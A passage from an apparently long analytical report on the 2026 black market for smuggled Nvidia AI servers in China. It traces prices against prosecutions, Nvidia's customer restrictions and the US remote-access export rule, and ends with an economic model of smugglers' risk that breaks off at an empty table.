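An earlier internal investigation gives reason for caution about that result. In 2024 it reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to get around the controls, although prosecutors say the scheme was running at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American listed companies, has now subpoenaed documents about Supermicro's customers, including the one at the centre of the case.

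### How much supply the case could have removed

By Epoch AI's estimates, Company-1's servers provided roughly 141,000 H100e if all of them reached China, or 21% of the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024 and 2025. If only half did, the share was about 11%. Losing a channel of that size would reduce supply, but brokers with other sources could have made up some of the loss.

Most of the loss should also have come before the charges became public. Company-1's alleged purchases ended in 2025, and investigators were inspecting its warehouse that December. Traders who depended on it would have noticed missing deliveries long before news of an arrest.

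Prosecutors refer to H100s, H200s and B200s, but not to B300s, the chips in the servers whose price doubled. Going by the published allegations, then, closing this channel didn't remove any B300 servers from the market. It could still have raised their price if buyers who lost their B200s turned to B300s, suppliers became more careful with every customer, or smugglers began to take the risk of prison more seriously.

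In the same month, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced a smaller case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, who allegedly sought a few million dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to send to China through Thailand. So few chips would have made no noticeable difference to supply, but two announcements in one month may well have made other brokers nervous.

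### From 4 million yuan to 8 million

By the end of April a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, according to four people in the industry who spoke anonymously to Reuters. In June the Financial Times reported a price of more than 8 million yuan. The table converts all three prices at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Date | Price in China | US price | Premium | Share of servers a smuggler could lose |
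|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4m yuan | about $500,000 | 14% | 6% |
| April 2026 | about 7m yuan | about $550,000 | 82% | 41% |
| June 2026 | over 8m yuan | $550,000, if unchanged since April | at least 108% | at least 49% |

*The last column assumes handling costs of $4,700 a chip and no punishment.*

The profit on a delivered server grew much faster than its price. After handling costs, a smuggler made about $34,000 on a B300 server in late 2025 and about $412,000 in April 2026, twelve times as much. The starting margin was so thin that a 75% price rise could increase the profit that much. The thin margin also makes the late 2025 profit very uncertain, because a small error in the price changes it a lot. If the earlier price was 4.4 million yuan, the profit then was about $91,000 and grew less than fivefold.

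Prices had begun to rise before the Supermicro charges. Pan, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported that they had climbed since early in the year, then rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure. The reporters give no price for February or early March, so anything from a small part to more than half of the 3 million yuan increase by April could have come before 19 March.

Later accounts made the arrest more prominent. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), which relies on the Reuters report, lists it first among the causes of the price increase, ahead of tighter enforcement and Chinese demand. That order may simply reflect which event readers had heard of. Reuters' sources described a wider crackdown that had dried up supply.

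In 2025 Nvidia maintained there was no evidence of diversion, but in April 2026 it told Reuters that unlawful diversion was "a recipe for failure" and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective". The higher prices are consistent with effective enforcement, but they also made each successful delivery far more profitable.

### Old servers, workstation cards and rentals

Other Nvidia hardware became more expensive too, not just the B300. By June, according to the Financial Times, the price of A100 servers had risen from 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. The price of the RTX 6000 Pro, a card for powerful desktop workstations, had risen from 50,000 yuan to 130,000.

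| Hardware | Earlier price | Price by June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | about 4m yuan | over 8m yuan | over 100% |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 yuan | 130,000 yuan | 160% |
| A100 server | 200,000 yuan | up to 600,000 yuan | up to 200% |

If the 200,000 yuan bought an eight-GPU server, the price of an A100 had fallen to about $3,600, from the $22,500 that Chinese distributors were asking in July 2024. At 600,000 yuan, it was about $10,700, roughly what legal buyers used to pay for a new one. Some owners could therefore sell a chip several years old for what they had paid for it.

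Border enforcement can't have directly caused the rise in A100 prices. Many A100 servers were already in China, some since before the controls, and arrests in California couldn't remove them. Their price could rise only because more people wanted them or because owners held on to them. Some buyers may have turned to A100s because newer servers had become too scarce or expensive, in which case enforcement against B300 smuggling could have raised A100 prices indirectly.

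Rents also rose relative to American ones. In 2024 Chinese data centres charged about 40% less than American ones for an A100 server, but in 2026 they charged the American rate or more. Since rents depend on how many servers are already installed, this suggests that Chinese demand for computing had caught up with the installed supply, even though smugglers had added many servers in 2025.

Some of this demand moved from buying to renting. Pan and colleagues report that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. Others had been priced out. When a company rents, the data centre's owner takes on much of the legal exposure but still has to buy the server, so renting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of smuggled machines.

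A B300 server bought at April's price would be a doubtful investment if it were rented out at the American rate. An owner who pays 1.8 times the American price and charges the American rent needs about 1.8 times as long to earn the money back, with no warranty in the meantime. Data centres that bought at 7 million yuan must have expected rents to rise further, or had customers who would pay well above the American rate. Alternatively, few data centres may have bought at that price, and the quotes may have come from a market with little trade.

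### Demand, memory and Huawei

Reports from these months attribute the higher prices both to enforcement and to fast-growing use of AI models in China, where chatbots and AI systems that write software need more and more computing power. That demand explains the A100 and rental prices better than the arrests do, and it could have been pushing up prices from January, before the charges.

The frozen H200 trade added to the pressure by leaving Chinese buyers without a legal supply of Nvidia chips. China caused part of the shortage itself, because if its customs had let the H200s in, some of the people bidding for smuggled B300s could have bought H200s instead.

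Higher memory prices were another cause. Servers contain a lot of memory, and its price rose worldwide, so legal servers became more expensive too. The American price of a B300 server rose by about $50,000 between late 2025 and April, while the Chinese price rose by about $430,000. Even if memory accounted for the entire American increase, a similar rise in costs would explain only about 12% of the Chinese one.

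Chinese-made chips were the main thing that could have held prices down. Semafor reported that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling to get Huawei chips after a new AI model provided some evidence that the chips could perform at a very high level. A company that can use Huawei chips has less reason to pay 7 million yuan for a smuggled server. But the B300 price kept rising until June, perhaps because Huawei couldn't make enough chips or many companies still preferred Nvidia's.

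### The Keelung case

Taiwan, where Supermicro's servers had stopped on their way to Company-1, opened its own investigation. In July the authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning about sales to a technology company, according to Gerut. Tom's Hardware reports raids on some of the company's offices and on six people's homes. Supermicro denies that anyone raided its premises and says it gave investigators access to the employees' workstations and devices.

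On 24 August prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged senior managers from the Taiwanese branches of international companies and from local firms. They are accused of illegally selling Supermicro servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China, but the charges are unproven. The defendants include Supermicro staff and a manager at Nvidia. *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) gives their number as eight in its headline, while *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) and Tom's Hardware give it as nine.

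The case concerns the same kind of server whose price had doubled. Its 130 servers would hold 1,040 chips, far fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. How much the sellers could have made depended on when they sold. For 130 servers, the gap between the American and Chinese prices was about $9 million in late 2025 and $58 million in April.

The detentions and charges came too late to explain the June price, unless traders had heard of the investigation earlier. But they gave people in the industry a new reason for caution. Prosecutors in Singapore had accused buyers of fraud for lying to their suppliers, while in Keelung the alleged offence was the sale to China itself. Some of the accused in Keelung worked for the companies that made the servers and chips.

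## September to December 2026: Nvidia and Washington close the Southeast Asian routes

The price of a B300 server in China doubled in the first half of 2026, then rose even faster, from just over 8 million yuan in June to around 22 million at the start of December. Freedom Bunker reports that the December figure comes from three resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post. The table gives the prices in between, converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

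| Date (2026) | Price in dollars | Price in yuan | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | about $2m | about 14m | A Shenzhen vendor, from memory |
| October | $2.8m | about 20m | Financial Times |
| November | $3m to $3.4m | 20m to 24m | Shenzhen vendors, to the Washington Post |
| Early December | about $3.1m | 22m | Three resellers, to the South China Morning Post |

The September price is the least reliable, because a vendor named Wu recalled it two months later, according to The Insider. But the three resellers also remembered paying or charging about 15 million yuan a few months before December, which is close to Wu's figure. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, in Tom's Hardware, brought the October price to a wider public. It calls the machine a rack, which usually means a much bigger system, but it also gives a price of about $600,000 outside China,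 which fits a single eight-GPU server.

The November and December quotes overlap. The resellers said the price had held steady for a few weeks, so the gap between 20 million and 22 million yuan probably comes from asking different sellers.

### Five times the American price, or two and a half

Reports from these weeks disagree far more about the premium than about the Chinese price. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the server. For the American price, The Washington Post used an estimate of $500,000 to $600,000 by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The South China Morning Post used third-party listings in the United States, which ran from $770,000 to $1.2 million depending on the manufacturer. The table shows the premium implied by each American price when the Chinese price is $3 million.

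| American price | Where it comes from | Price ratio | Share of servers a smuggler could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Thubron, June | 7.5 | 85% |
| $500,000 to $600,000 | Chan's estimate, November | 5 to 6 | 79% to 82% |
| $550,000 | Reuters' sources, April | 5.5 | 80% |
| $770,000 | Lowest listing | 3.9 | 73% |
| $1.2m | Highest listing | 2.5 | 59% |

*The last column assumes handling costs of $4,700 a chip and no punishment.*

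The prices differ partly because the machines' specifications differ, and a listing also includes the reseller's margin. Memory had also become more expensive during the year, so the $550,000 that Reuters' sources gave in April may have been too low by December. The Chinese quotes don't come with specifications, so nobody can match them to the equivalent American machine.

The lower American prices are probably the better comparison for judging a smuggler's incentives, because people who buy hundreds of servers don't pay the price listed online for one. Alan Hao Hsu, for example, paid Lenovo slightly less than the usual price for his H100s. The online listings better reflect what a small American customer would have to pay today.

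The ratio rose from about 1.8 in April to at least 2.5 in December, whichever American listing is used. The gap between the two prices grew from about $450,000 a server to between $1.8 million and $2.6 million.

### Nvidia's shorter customer list

Nvidia began restricting its customers before Washington changed the law. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. Nair's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* says that Nvidia's staff now visit data centres, check contracts and interview end users, paying closest attention to Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. More than half of the previous customers failed the first review. Many of these were neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers that failed can reapply after making changes.

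The report relies on three anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't verify it. If it's accurate, the list was aimed at pass-through companies, the weakest point in the known schemes. Visits alone don't rule out smuggling, since prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants filled warehouses with replica servers for the inspectors. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that in early October US officials were still pointing to gaps in Nvidia's checks.

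The list also pushed Chinese companies towards renting. Companies that could no longer get servers through a Malaysian buyer could still lease them in a Malaysian data centre, and Tom's Hardware reports that more did so. Tencent has a deal to rent 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, has discussed renting at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe. One source said the proposed terms would require it to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer.

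Nvidia then moved to restrict renting too. In early November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia passed the rule on verbally through its sales and regional teams, and no document setting it out has become public. The company has neither confirmed nor denied the rule, which reportedly applies worldwide but only to new deals.

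A 51% quota is hard to meet for a company that built its business on Chinese customers. For every 100 servers it rents to them, it must rent 104 to other customers, so a neocloud with only Chinese customers would have to more than double in size or give up some of its leases. One group in Singapore told the Financial Times that it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

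Southeast Asian companies that want to become official Nvidia cloud partners must also accept Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking system. Unlike the quota, tracking could make it harder to move a server to China unnoticed.

### The November rule

American law had allowed Chinese customers to rent chips located abroad. A customer in Shenzhen could log in to a server held lawfully in the Malaysian state of Johor, as the investor Stephen Wu explains in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. The Commerce Department set out to close that gap with a rule on remote access.

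The press gives two dates for it, and both are right. BIS released the text on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). (A third date, 15 November, appears in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).)

The first part of the rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how many calculations a chip can do, weighted by their precision. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and about 20 other places, including Russia and Iran. It is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips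 Abroad* (2026). It is also equivalent to roughly 300 B200s, or fewer than 40 servers.

A small start-up could therefore keep renting abroad, at least under this part of the rule. Moonshot's 8,000 Blackwell chips would be more than 25 times the limit. Splitting a large lease between sites that share work doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users.

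The second part matters more for smuggling. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for a US-headquartered company that meets reporting requirements. Until November, a supplier who believed a Malaysian buyer's story could ship the servers without a licence. Now BIS has to approve the order first, so a pass-through company has to convince the US government as well as the supplier.

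BIS also expects sellers to keep records of how a data centre screens its customers, including who ultimately owns those customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign. If a data centre starts renting too much capacity to Chinese companies after the chips are installed, its operator needs permission.

The new rules have two grace periods. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. So some servers could still reach Southeast Asia lawfully in December, and large existing leases could run through the winter.

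Cloud companies may challenge the rule. BIS says it has barred this kind of renting since October 2023, because its rule from that month covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly disbelieves that claim, with some reason. WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to control remote access. The House passed that bill, but the Senate hadn't voted on it by early November.

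Washington was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is odd for an agency to say about its own regulation. The Insider reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of ignoring the leakage of chips to China. These divisions make it hard to predict how strictly BIS will handle licence applications.

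### The halt in shipments

Ten days after BIS released the rule, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped server shipments to all of the five countries except Brazil. *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, CNA's republication of the story, says Dell and Supermicro told buyers in the region that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship. Three people who knew about the matter confirmed this but didn't know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment.

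The immediate reason seems to have been confusion. One cloud executive complained that the 90 days were running out and nobody knew how to apply for the new licence. Lenders also became nervous. Aolani, a Singapore company that planned to rent computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, lost access to about $500 million of credit when some of its bankers stopped lending.

The halt affects far more legal trade than smuggling. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Nvidia has a strong incentive to resume shipments to such a large market, so the halt may well end once it and its partners have worked out the licensing.

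Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports linked him personally to a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Huang has long argued for selling chips to China, so many in the region hoped his return would mean looser enforcement, but CNA reported little sign of that. Some Shenzhen traders blamed the high prices partly on the leadership turmoil, according to Dir.bg's *Американските санкции не спират търговията с чипове на Nvidia в Китай*.

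About five-sixths of the price increase came before BIS released its rule. The price rose by nearly 12 million yuan between June and October, and by a little over 2 million between October and December. Vendors told the Washington Post in November that prices had jumped in recent weeks because of tighter US controls, but they had risen more between September and October. Traders may have seen the rule coming, since lawyers had long been waiting for it.

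The halt has even less to do with the recorded prices. The three resellers said at the start of December that 22 million yuan had been the going rate for a few weeks, so the price had probably reached that level by the time Nvidia stopped the shipments. Servers also take time to travel through two or three countries, so any shortage the halt caused would mostly appear in 2027.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows why renting and smuggling are hard to police separately. The Singapore company bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, which US rules appeared to allow. A company like that has a legitimate reason to order thousands of servers, so its orders would look the same even if some of the servers later went to China.

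The company spent about $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips over two years, according to press reports cited by The Insider. About 50,000 chips are missing from its data centres, by Epoch AI's count. At $300,000 to $350,000 for an eight-GPU server, $4.8 billion would buy between 110,000 and 128,000 chips, so the missing chips would be around 40% to 45% of its purchases. This estimate is rough because the spending figure and the missing-chip count come from different sources.

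A gap in the count doesn't prove smuggling either, because the missing chips may be in storage or in a data centre that the people counting didn't know about.

Bloomberg reported, according to Hindustan Times, that two Chinese companies installed restricted Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. If that's right, the chips must have entered China in breach of US controls, though they didn't necessarily come from Megaspeed.

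On 25 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, as Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports. Suppliers now need a licence to send the company anything that US export rules cover. The listing is an administrative measure, and the Justice Department is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke the rules. Prosecutors haven't charged Alice Huang with anything. Nvidia has denied knowingly breaking the restrictions.

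The listing should stop Megaspeed from buying more chips, but it does nothing about those already missing. If all 50,000 reached China, they arrived before the price of a B300 server rose from 8 million to 22 million yuan.

### Earthmade

On 1 October federal agents arrested Greg Lui, 38, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent servers worth more than $300 million, containing restricted Nvidia chips, to China in 2023 and 2024. The servers first went to Malaysia and Singapore, and the group gave American manufacturers false documents about the final destination, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

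According to the announcement, Lui allegedly bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. That is at the bottom of the range that legal buyers paid, so he apparently paid no premium. Smuggled H100 servers sold for about $400,000 each in China in 2024, and at that price the 27 would have brought in $10.8 million. The $3.2 million difference would have had to cover freight, middlemen and any profit.

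If the $300 million is what the group paid, and the rest of the servers cost the same, it bought about 1,070 servers with some 8,500 chips. If it's the resale value, the group bought closer to 6,000 chips. Either number would make Earthmade one of the larger alleged cases, since the cases on Epoch AI's list, apart from Supermicro and Megaspeed, add up to about 28,000 H100e. Epoch AI published the list months before the arrest, but some of Lui's servers could already be on it under the name of a broker who spoke to journalists.

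Lui is charged with one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. The charges are unproven and carry a possible sentence of more than 20 years. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because they thought he might flee.

His arrest can't have removed any B300s from the market, because the alleged shipments ended in 2024, before the chip existed. It may still have worried other smugglers, because it showed that they could be arrested two years after their last delivery.

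### Out of stock in Shenzhen

Few servers appear to have been for sale in China in the autumn, though no one has counted how many entered the country. Two of the three resellers told the South China Morning Post that buyers had to wait several weeks or longer, whereas in 2024 distributors had promised smuggled H100s in a week or two. A Shenzhen reseller with no B300s to sell or rent was offering H200s, H100s and even A100s instead.

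Washington Post reporters heard several prices for B300 servers in Huaqiangbei but couldn't confirm that any existed, according to Dir.bg. They did see two weaker products, the GeForce RTX 5090 gaming card and the RTX Pro 6000 workstation card. One vendor said that Russians and Iranians had been buying Nvidia chips from him for four or five years, The Insider reports. If so, some of the chips sold in Shenzhen leave China.

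Huge profits are consistent with the signs of scarcity. Hindustan Times reports that a trader told the New York Post that people in the business had made about $15 million a month from B300s and other AI chips. The claim is unverified, and it isn't clear whether it refers to one trader or to a group. With a gap of about $2.5 million between the Chinese and American prices of a server, it would take six servers a month to make that much. In late 2025, when the gap was about $71,000, it would have taken more than 200.

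### Rents up in China, down in America

方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that many customers who couldn't buy a server tried to rent one inside China. Rents for B300s there rose by nearly 10% after mid-November. In the United States they fell by about 7%, from $7.72 an hour per chip in October to $7.19 in late November, according to the tracking service Liquid Compute.

If rents in both countries had started at the same level, Chinese rents would now be about 18% higher. This is a rough estimate, because the Chinese figure comes from a single reseller and the two changes cover different periods.

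The timing fits the rule, which made large new leases abroad harder to get and sent some customers back to the Chinese market. Most existing leases abroad could continue until February, so the rule had probably not had its full effect on Chinese rents by the start of December.

Rents are still hard to reconcile with server prices. In April they had reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, according to The Standard. At that rent, it would take about three years to recover the price of a 7 million yuan server and almost ten to recover the price of a 22 million yuan one, before electricity and staff costs. Rents would have to have tripled since April for a server to look as good an investment as it did then.

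Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent a B300 server continuously for about six years at the American rate, which is probably longer than the chips will be worth running. An American who buys the server for $550,000 would earn that back in 13 months of rent.

Anyone who pays 22 million yuan must therefore either have a use for the server worth far more than the rent or be unable to rent one. Some developers may be in that position, especially if they don't want their data on someone else's machine. Or, as in April, few servers may sell at the quoted price.

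### B300s for sale everywhere else

Shenzhen was short of B300s, but other countries had what Sean Johnstone, a technology specialist at Goldman Sachs, called a temporary glut. He said in late November that an unusually large number of installed B300 systems had come up for sale since the rule, Freedom Bunker reports. Southeast Asian data centres were apparently selling them because they no longer wanted to depend on Chinese customers.

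Most of these servers could end up with American or European cloud companies, which would explain some of the fall in American rents. But a used B300 server in Malaysia is worth several times as much in China, and its seller may need to sell quickly. Nvidia's customer list and the new licences apply mainly to servers entering the region, so they do less to prevent the sale of those already there.

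The one earlier allegation of this kind came from The Information, which reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model with thousands of chips taken out of data centres abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that the idea "seems far-fetched", according to The Korea Times.

### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Chinese companies were also buying whatever Nvidia could still sell them. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards and ordered over 6 million of the RTX Pro 5500, a new card that complies with the export rules. Nvidia could make perhaps 3 million in 2027. Buyers tend to over-order when they expect to receive only a fraction of what they request, so real demand is probably well below 6 million. The card has less than a third of the B300's memory and lacks the fast links between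 chips that large models need.

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese chips, according to 方. That could eventually weaken the black market, but Chinese production was still too small. Total supply for 2026 was up to 3.5 million chips, while demand exceeded 5 million.

The H200, the best legal alternative, was still scarce in China. At the end of October an eight-GPU H200 server cost over $900,000 there, about three times as much as a year earlier. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, and only small quantities were reaching some big internet companies.

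An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to roughly 600,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China in 2024 and 2025. If the Chinese government let in the chips already at its border, it could add nearly as much computing power as smugglers did in those two years.

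## Did enforcement raise the prices, and did higher prices bring more smuggling?

Chinese buyers paid a smaller premium in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, when almost nobody was enforcing the controls. In 2026 the premium and the number of prosecutions both rose sharply. The table lists the prices alongside the main enforcement events and the volume estimates. Each price ratio is the best single figure, with the range of reported prices in brackets.

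| Period | Price ratio | Main enforcement event | Estimated volume | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 2.0 for A100 cards (1.9 to 2.0) | None aimed at AI chips | Hundreds of chips in the year (25 to 5,000) | A few vendors' quotes; volume is a guess |
| 2024 | 1.4 for H100 servers (1.3 to 1.5) | No major prosecution | 136,000 to 169,000 chips (17,000 to 772,000) | Several brokers agree on the price; volume is modelled |
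| July 2025 | 1.5 for B200 servers (1.2 to 1.5) | Singapore charges, February | 216,000 to 280,000 chips in the year (110,000 to 751,000) | Sales contracts, but an uncertain US price; volume is modelled |
| Late 2025 | 1.1 for B300 servers (1.0 to 1.4) | Hao Global guilty plea, public in December | Part of the 2025 figure | Price recalled months later |
| April 2026 | 1.8 for B300 servers (1.4 to 1.8) | Supermicro charges, March | None | Traders' quotes |
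| June 2026 | 2.1 for B300 servers (2.1 to 2.9) | No single event | None | Traders' quotes |
| October 2026 | 4.7 for B300 servers (4.0 to 5.1) | Nvidia's shorter customer list, July; Keelung charges, August | None | Traders' quotes |
| December 2026 | 5.2 for B300 servers (2.6 to 6.3) | Licence rule for Southeast Asia, November | None | Traders' quotes; US prices disagree widely |

### Prices and volumes before 2026

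Between 2023 and 2024 the price ratio fell and the volume rose, which suggests that smuggling got easier. The rise in volume is too large to be explained by bad data, since the lowest figure for 2024 is more than three times the highest for 2023. The fall in the price ratio is less certain because it comes from comparing single A100s with whole H100 servers, but H100 prices also fell during 2024.

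In 2025 the ratio stayed about the same until the summer, and the volume probably rose. Supply must then have grown about as fast as demand. One distributor told the Financial Times that summer that the trade was "like a seafood market" with no shortage. DIGITIMES reported that demand for the B200, H100 and H200 remained strong, so Washington's promise to allow H20 sales again may have reduced demand less than some traders thought.

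By the end of 2025 the black-market premium had nearly disappeared, even though Singapore had charged three men and American agents had seized tens of millions of dollars of chips from the Hao Global network. Either this enforcement didn't reduce supply, or smugglers more than replaced the lost chips.

The test can't be applied to 2026 because there is no volume estimate. Long waits and empty stockrooms in the autumn suggest that fewer servers were arriving, but strong demand could also have caused them.

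### What drove prices up in 2026

Demand explains much of the rise in the first half of the year. A100 servers tripled in price while B300 servers doubled, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. On its own, a crackdown on B300 smuggling would lead some buyers to switch to the A100 and raise its price too, but normally by less than the B300's. The A100's price rose by more, which suggests that Chinese companies wanted more computing power of every kind. The comparison is imperfect because the A100 increase is measured from a very low starting price to the top of the later range, 600,000 yuan per server.

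Usage figures from Chinese AI developers are direct evidence of that demand. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times the December level, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by The Standard. They measured use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Most of that work didn't run on smuggled B300s, but even a small part of such growth could exceed what a market this size can supply.

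US rental prices give a rough idea of how much worldwide demand contributed to the price rise. The cost of renting a B300 rose 70%, from $4.55 an hour in November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. If what Chinese buyers would pay for a server had also risen 70% and supply had stayed fixed, the price would have gone from 4 million yuan to 6.8 million. That is close to the April price but far below October's 20 million.

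The loss of legal alternatives fits the timing of the price rises less well. Chinese customs were already holding back the H200 in January, which can explain why prices started high in 2026 but not why they rose faster after June. Renting abroad, the other alternative, was growing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Renting abroad became much harder only in November, when Oracle cancelled its lease to Tencent and BIS issued its rule. By then the B300 price had reached 20 million yuan.

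Better prices for the months between June and October come from 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's report on the brokers in this market:

- In early August one supplier quoted $1.35 million (about 9.1 million yuan) for delivery in eight to twelve weeks.
- On 8 September a contract set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery in four to eight weeks. Servers in stock cost over 15 million that month.
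- By 10 October servers in stock cost over 17 million.

These dates fit a supply cut. The Financial Times reported in July that Nvidia had shortened its customer list. Based on delivery times in August, a server that Nvidia refused to supply in July would have been due in Shenzhen in September or October, when the price of servers in stock was climbing fastest. The Keelung charges in late August could have added to the effect by frightening suppliers.

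In September, a buyer could pay a third less by waiting a month or two and accepting the risk that the server would never come. Sellers seem to have underestimated how long the shortage would last, since few would have agreed to deliver in October for so much less than the September price if they had expected it to continue.

Part of that discount compensated buyers for the risk of being cheated. A broker gave the magazine the example of a seller who agrees to deliver for 7 million yuan, then finds that the market price has risen to 13 million. He can break the contract, pay a 30% penalty and still be 3.9 million yuan better off. Such defaults leave individual buyers without servers but don't change the number of servers in the country.

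The size of the supply cut depends on how much demand grew, which nobody has measured. From June to December, the price of a server rose 2.75-fold, from 8 million to 22 million yuan. If a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 1%, demand would have had to grow to 2.75 times its June level for sales volume to stay the same. If demand had only doubled, the number of servers sold would have fallen by 27%. If buyers were less price-sensitive, and a 1% price rise reduced purchases by only about 0.5%, demand growth of 66% could explain the whole price rise without any supply cut.

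Demand growth of 66% in half a year is conceivable, since Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese demand for AI chips could more than double in 2027. But Nvidia's customer list is the best explanation for why prices rose faster after the summer, because there was no comparable change in demand at that time. If enforcement includes what Nvidia did under pressure from Washington, it probably raised prices in 2026, though its share of the total rise is unknown.

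Rents measure the effect of the November rule better than server prices do. After the rule, B300 rents rose in China and fell in the United States, as expected if Chinese customers had to rent in China and Asian data centres had to replace them with American customers. The head of the rental tracker Liquid Compute said in a Bloomberg interview, which The Business Times republished, that data centres in the region were trying to find American customers.

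A different index supports this reading. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that rents for the B200, H100 and H200 rose in the last week of November while B300 rents fell. A general drop in demand would have lowered all four, whereas a glut of B300s from Asia would mainly lower B300 rents. But this index puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour and Liquid Compute puts it at $7.19, so a change of a few percent in either deserves some caution.

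### How the risk of punishment enters the price

Economists have studied this kind of market for decades, mostly with drugs in mind. The starting point is Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs gains against risks like anyone else. Let Y be his income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and p the probability of receiving it. With U for the value he puts on an outcome, his expected utility is

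EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Raising either p or f lowers this and deters some people. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters. A 2% chance of a $5 million punishment deters him as much as a 20% chance of a $500,000 one, because both cost him $100,000 on average. Becker pointed out that offenders who respond more to p than to f must, at the margin, like taking risks. If smugglers respond this way, police and prosecutors would do better to catch more of them than to seek longer sentences.

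In late 2025, a smuggler made about $34,000 on each B300 server after handling costs, so an expected punishment of $100,000 a server would have ended the trade. Those who kept trading must have thought the expected punishment was less than $34,000. If they valued prison and fines at $5 million a server, they put the chance of punishment below 0.7%. In December 2026, the same $100,000 would be only 4% of the margin.

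Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to drugs in *Risks and Prices* (1986). They argued that enforcement works like a tax, because dealers who stay in business charge their customers for the risks they run. They also explained that border seizures have little effect on street prices because drugs at that stage cost traffickers only a small fraction of the final price, so a lost load is cheap to replace.

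In late 2025, when the premium was low, a smuggler who lost a B300 server lost about $538,000, including handling, and needed 16 successful deliveries to make up for it. By December 2026, a single delivery earned enough to cover almost four lost servers. Seizures therefore hurt smugglers far less after a price rise, even when enforcement caused the rise.

The next table gives the share of servers a smuggler could lose in each period and still break even. The last column adds a punishment worth $5 million for each lost server.

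| Period | Price in China | US price | Break-even loss, no punishment | Break-even loss, $5m punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
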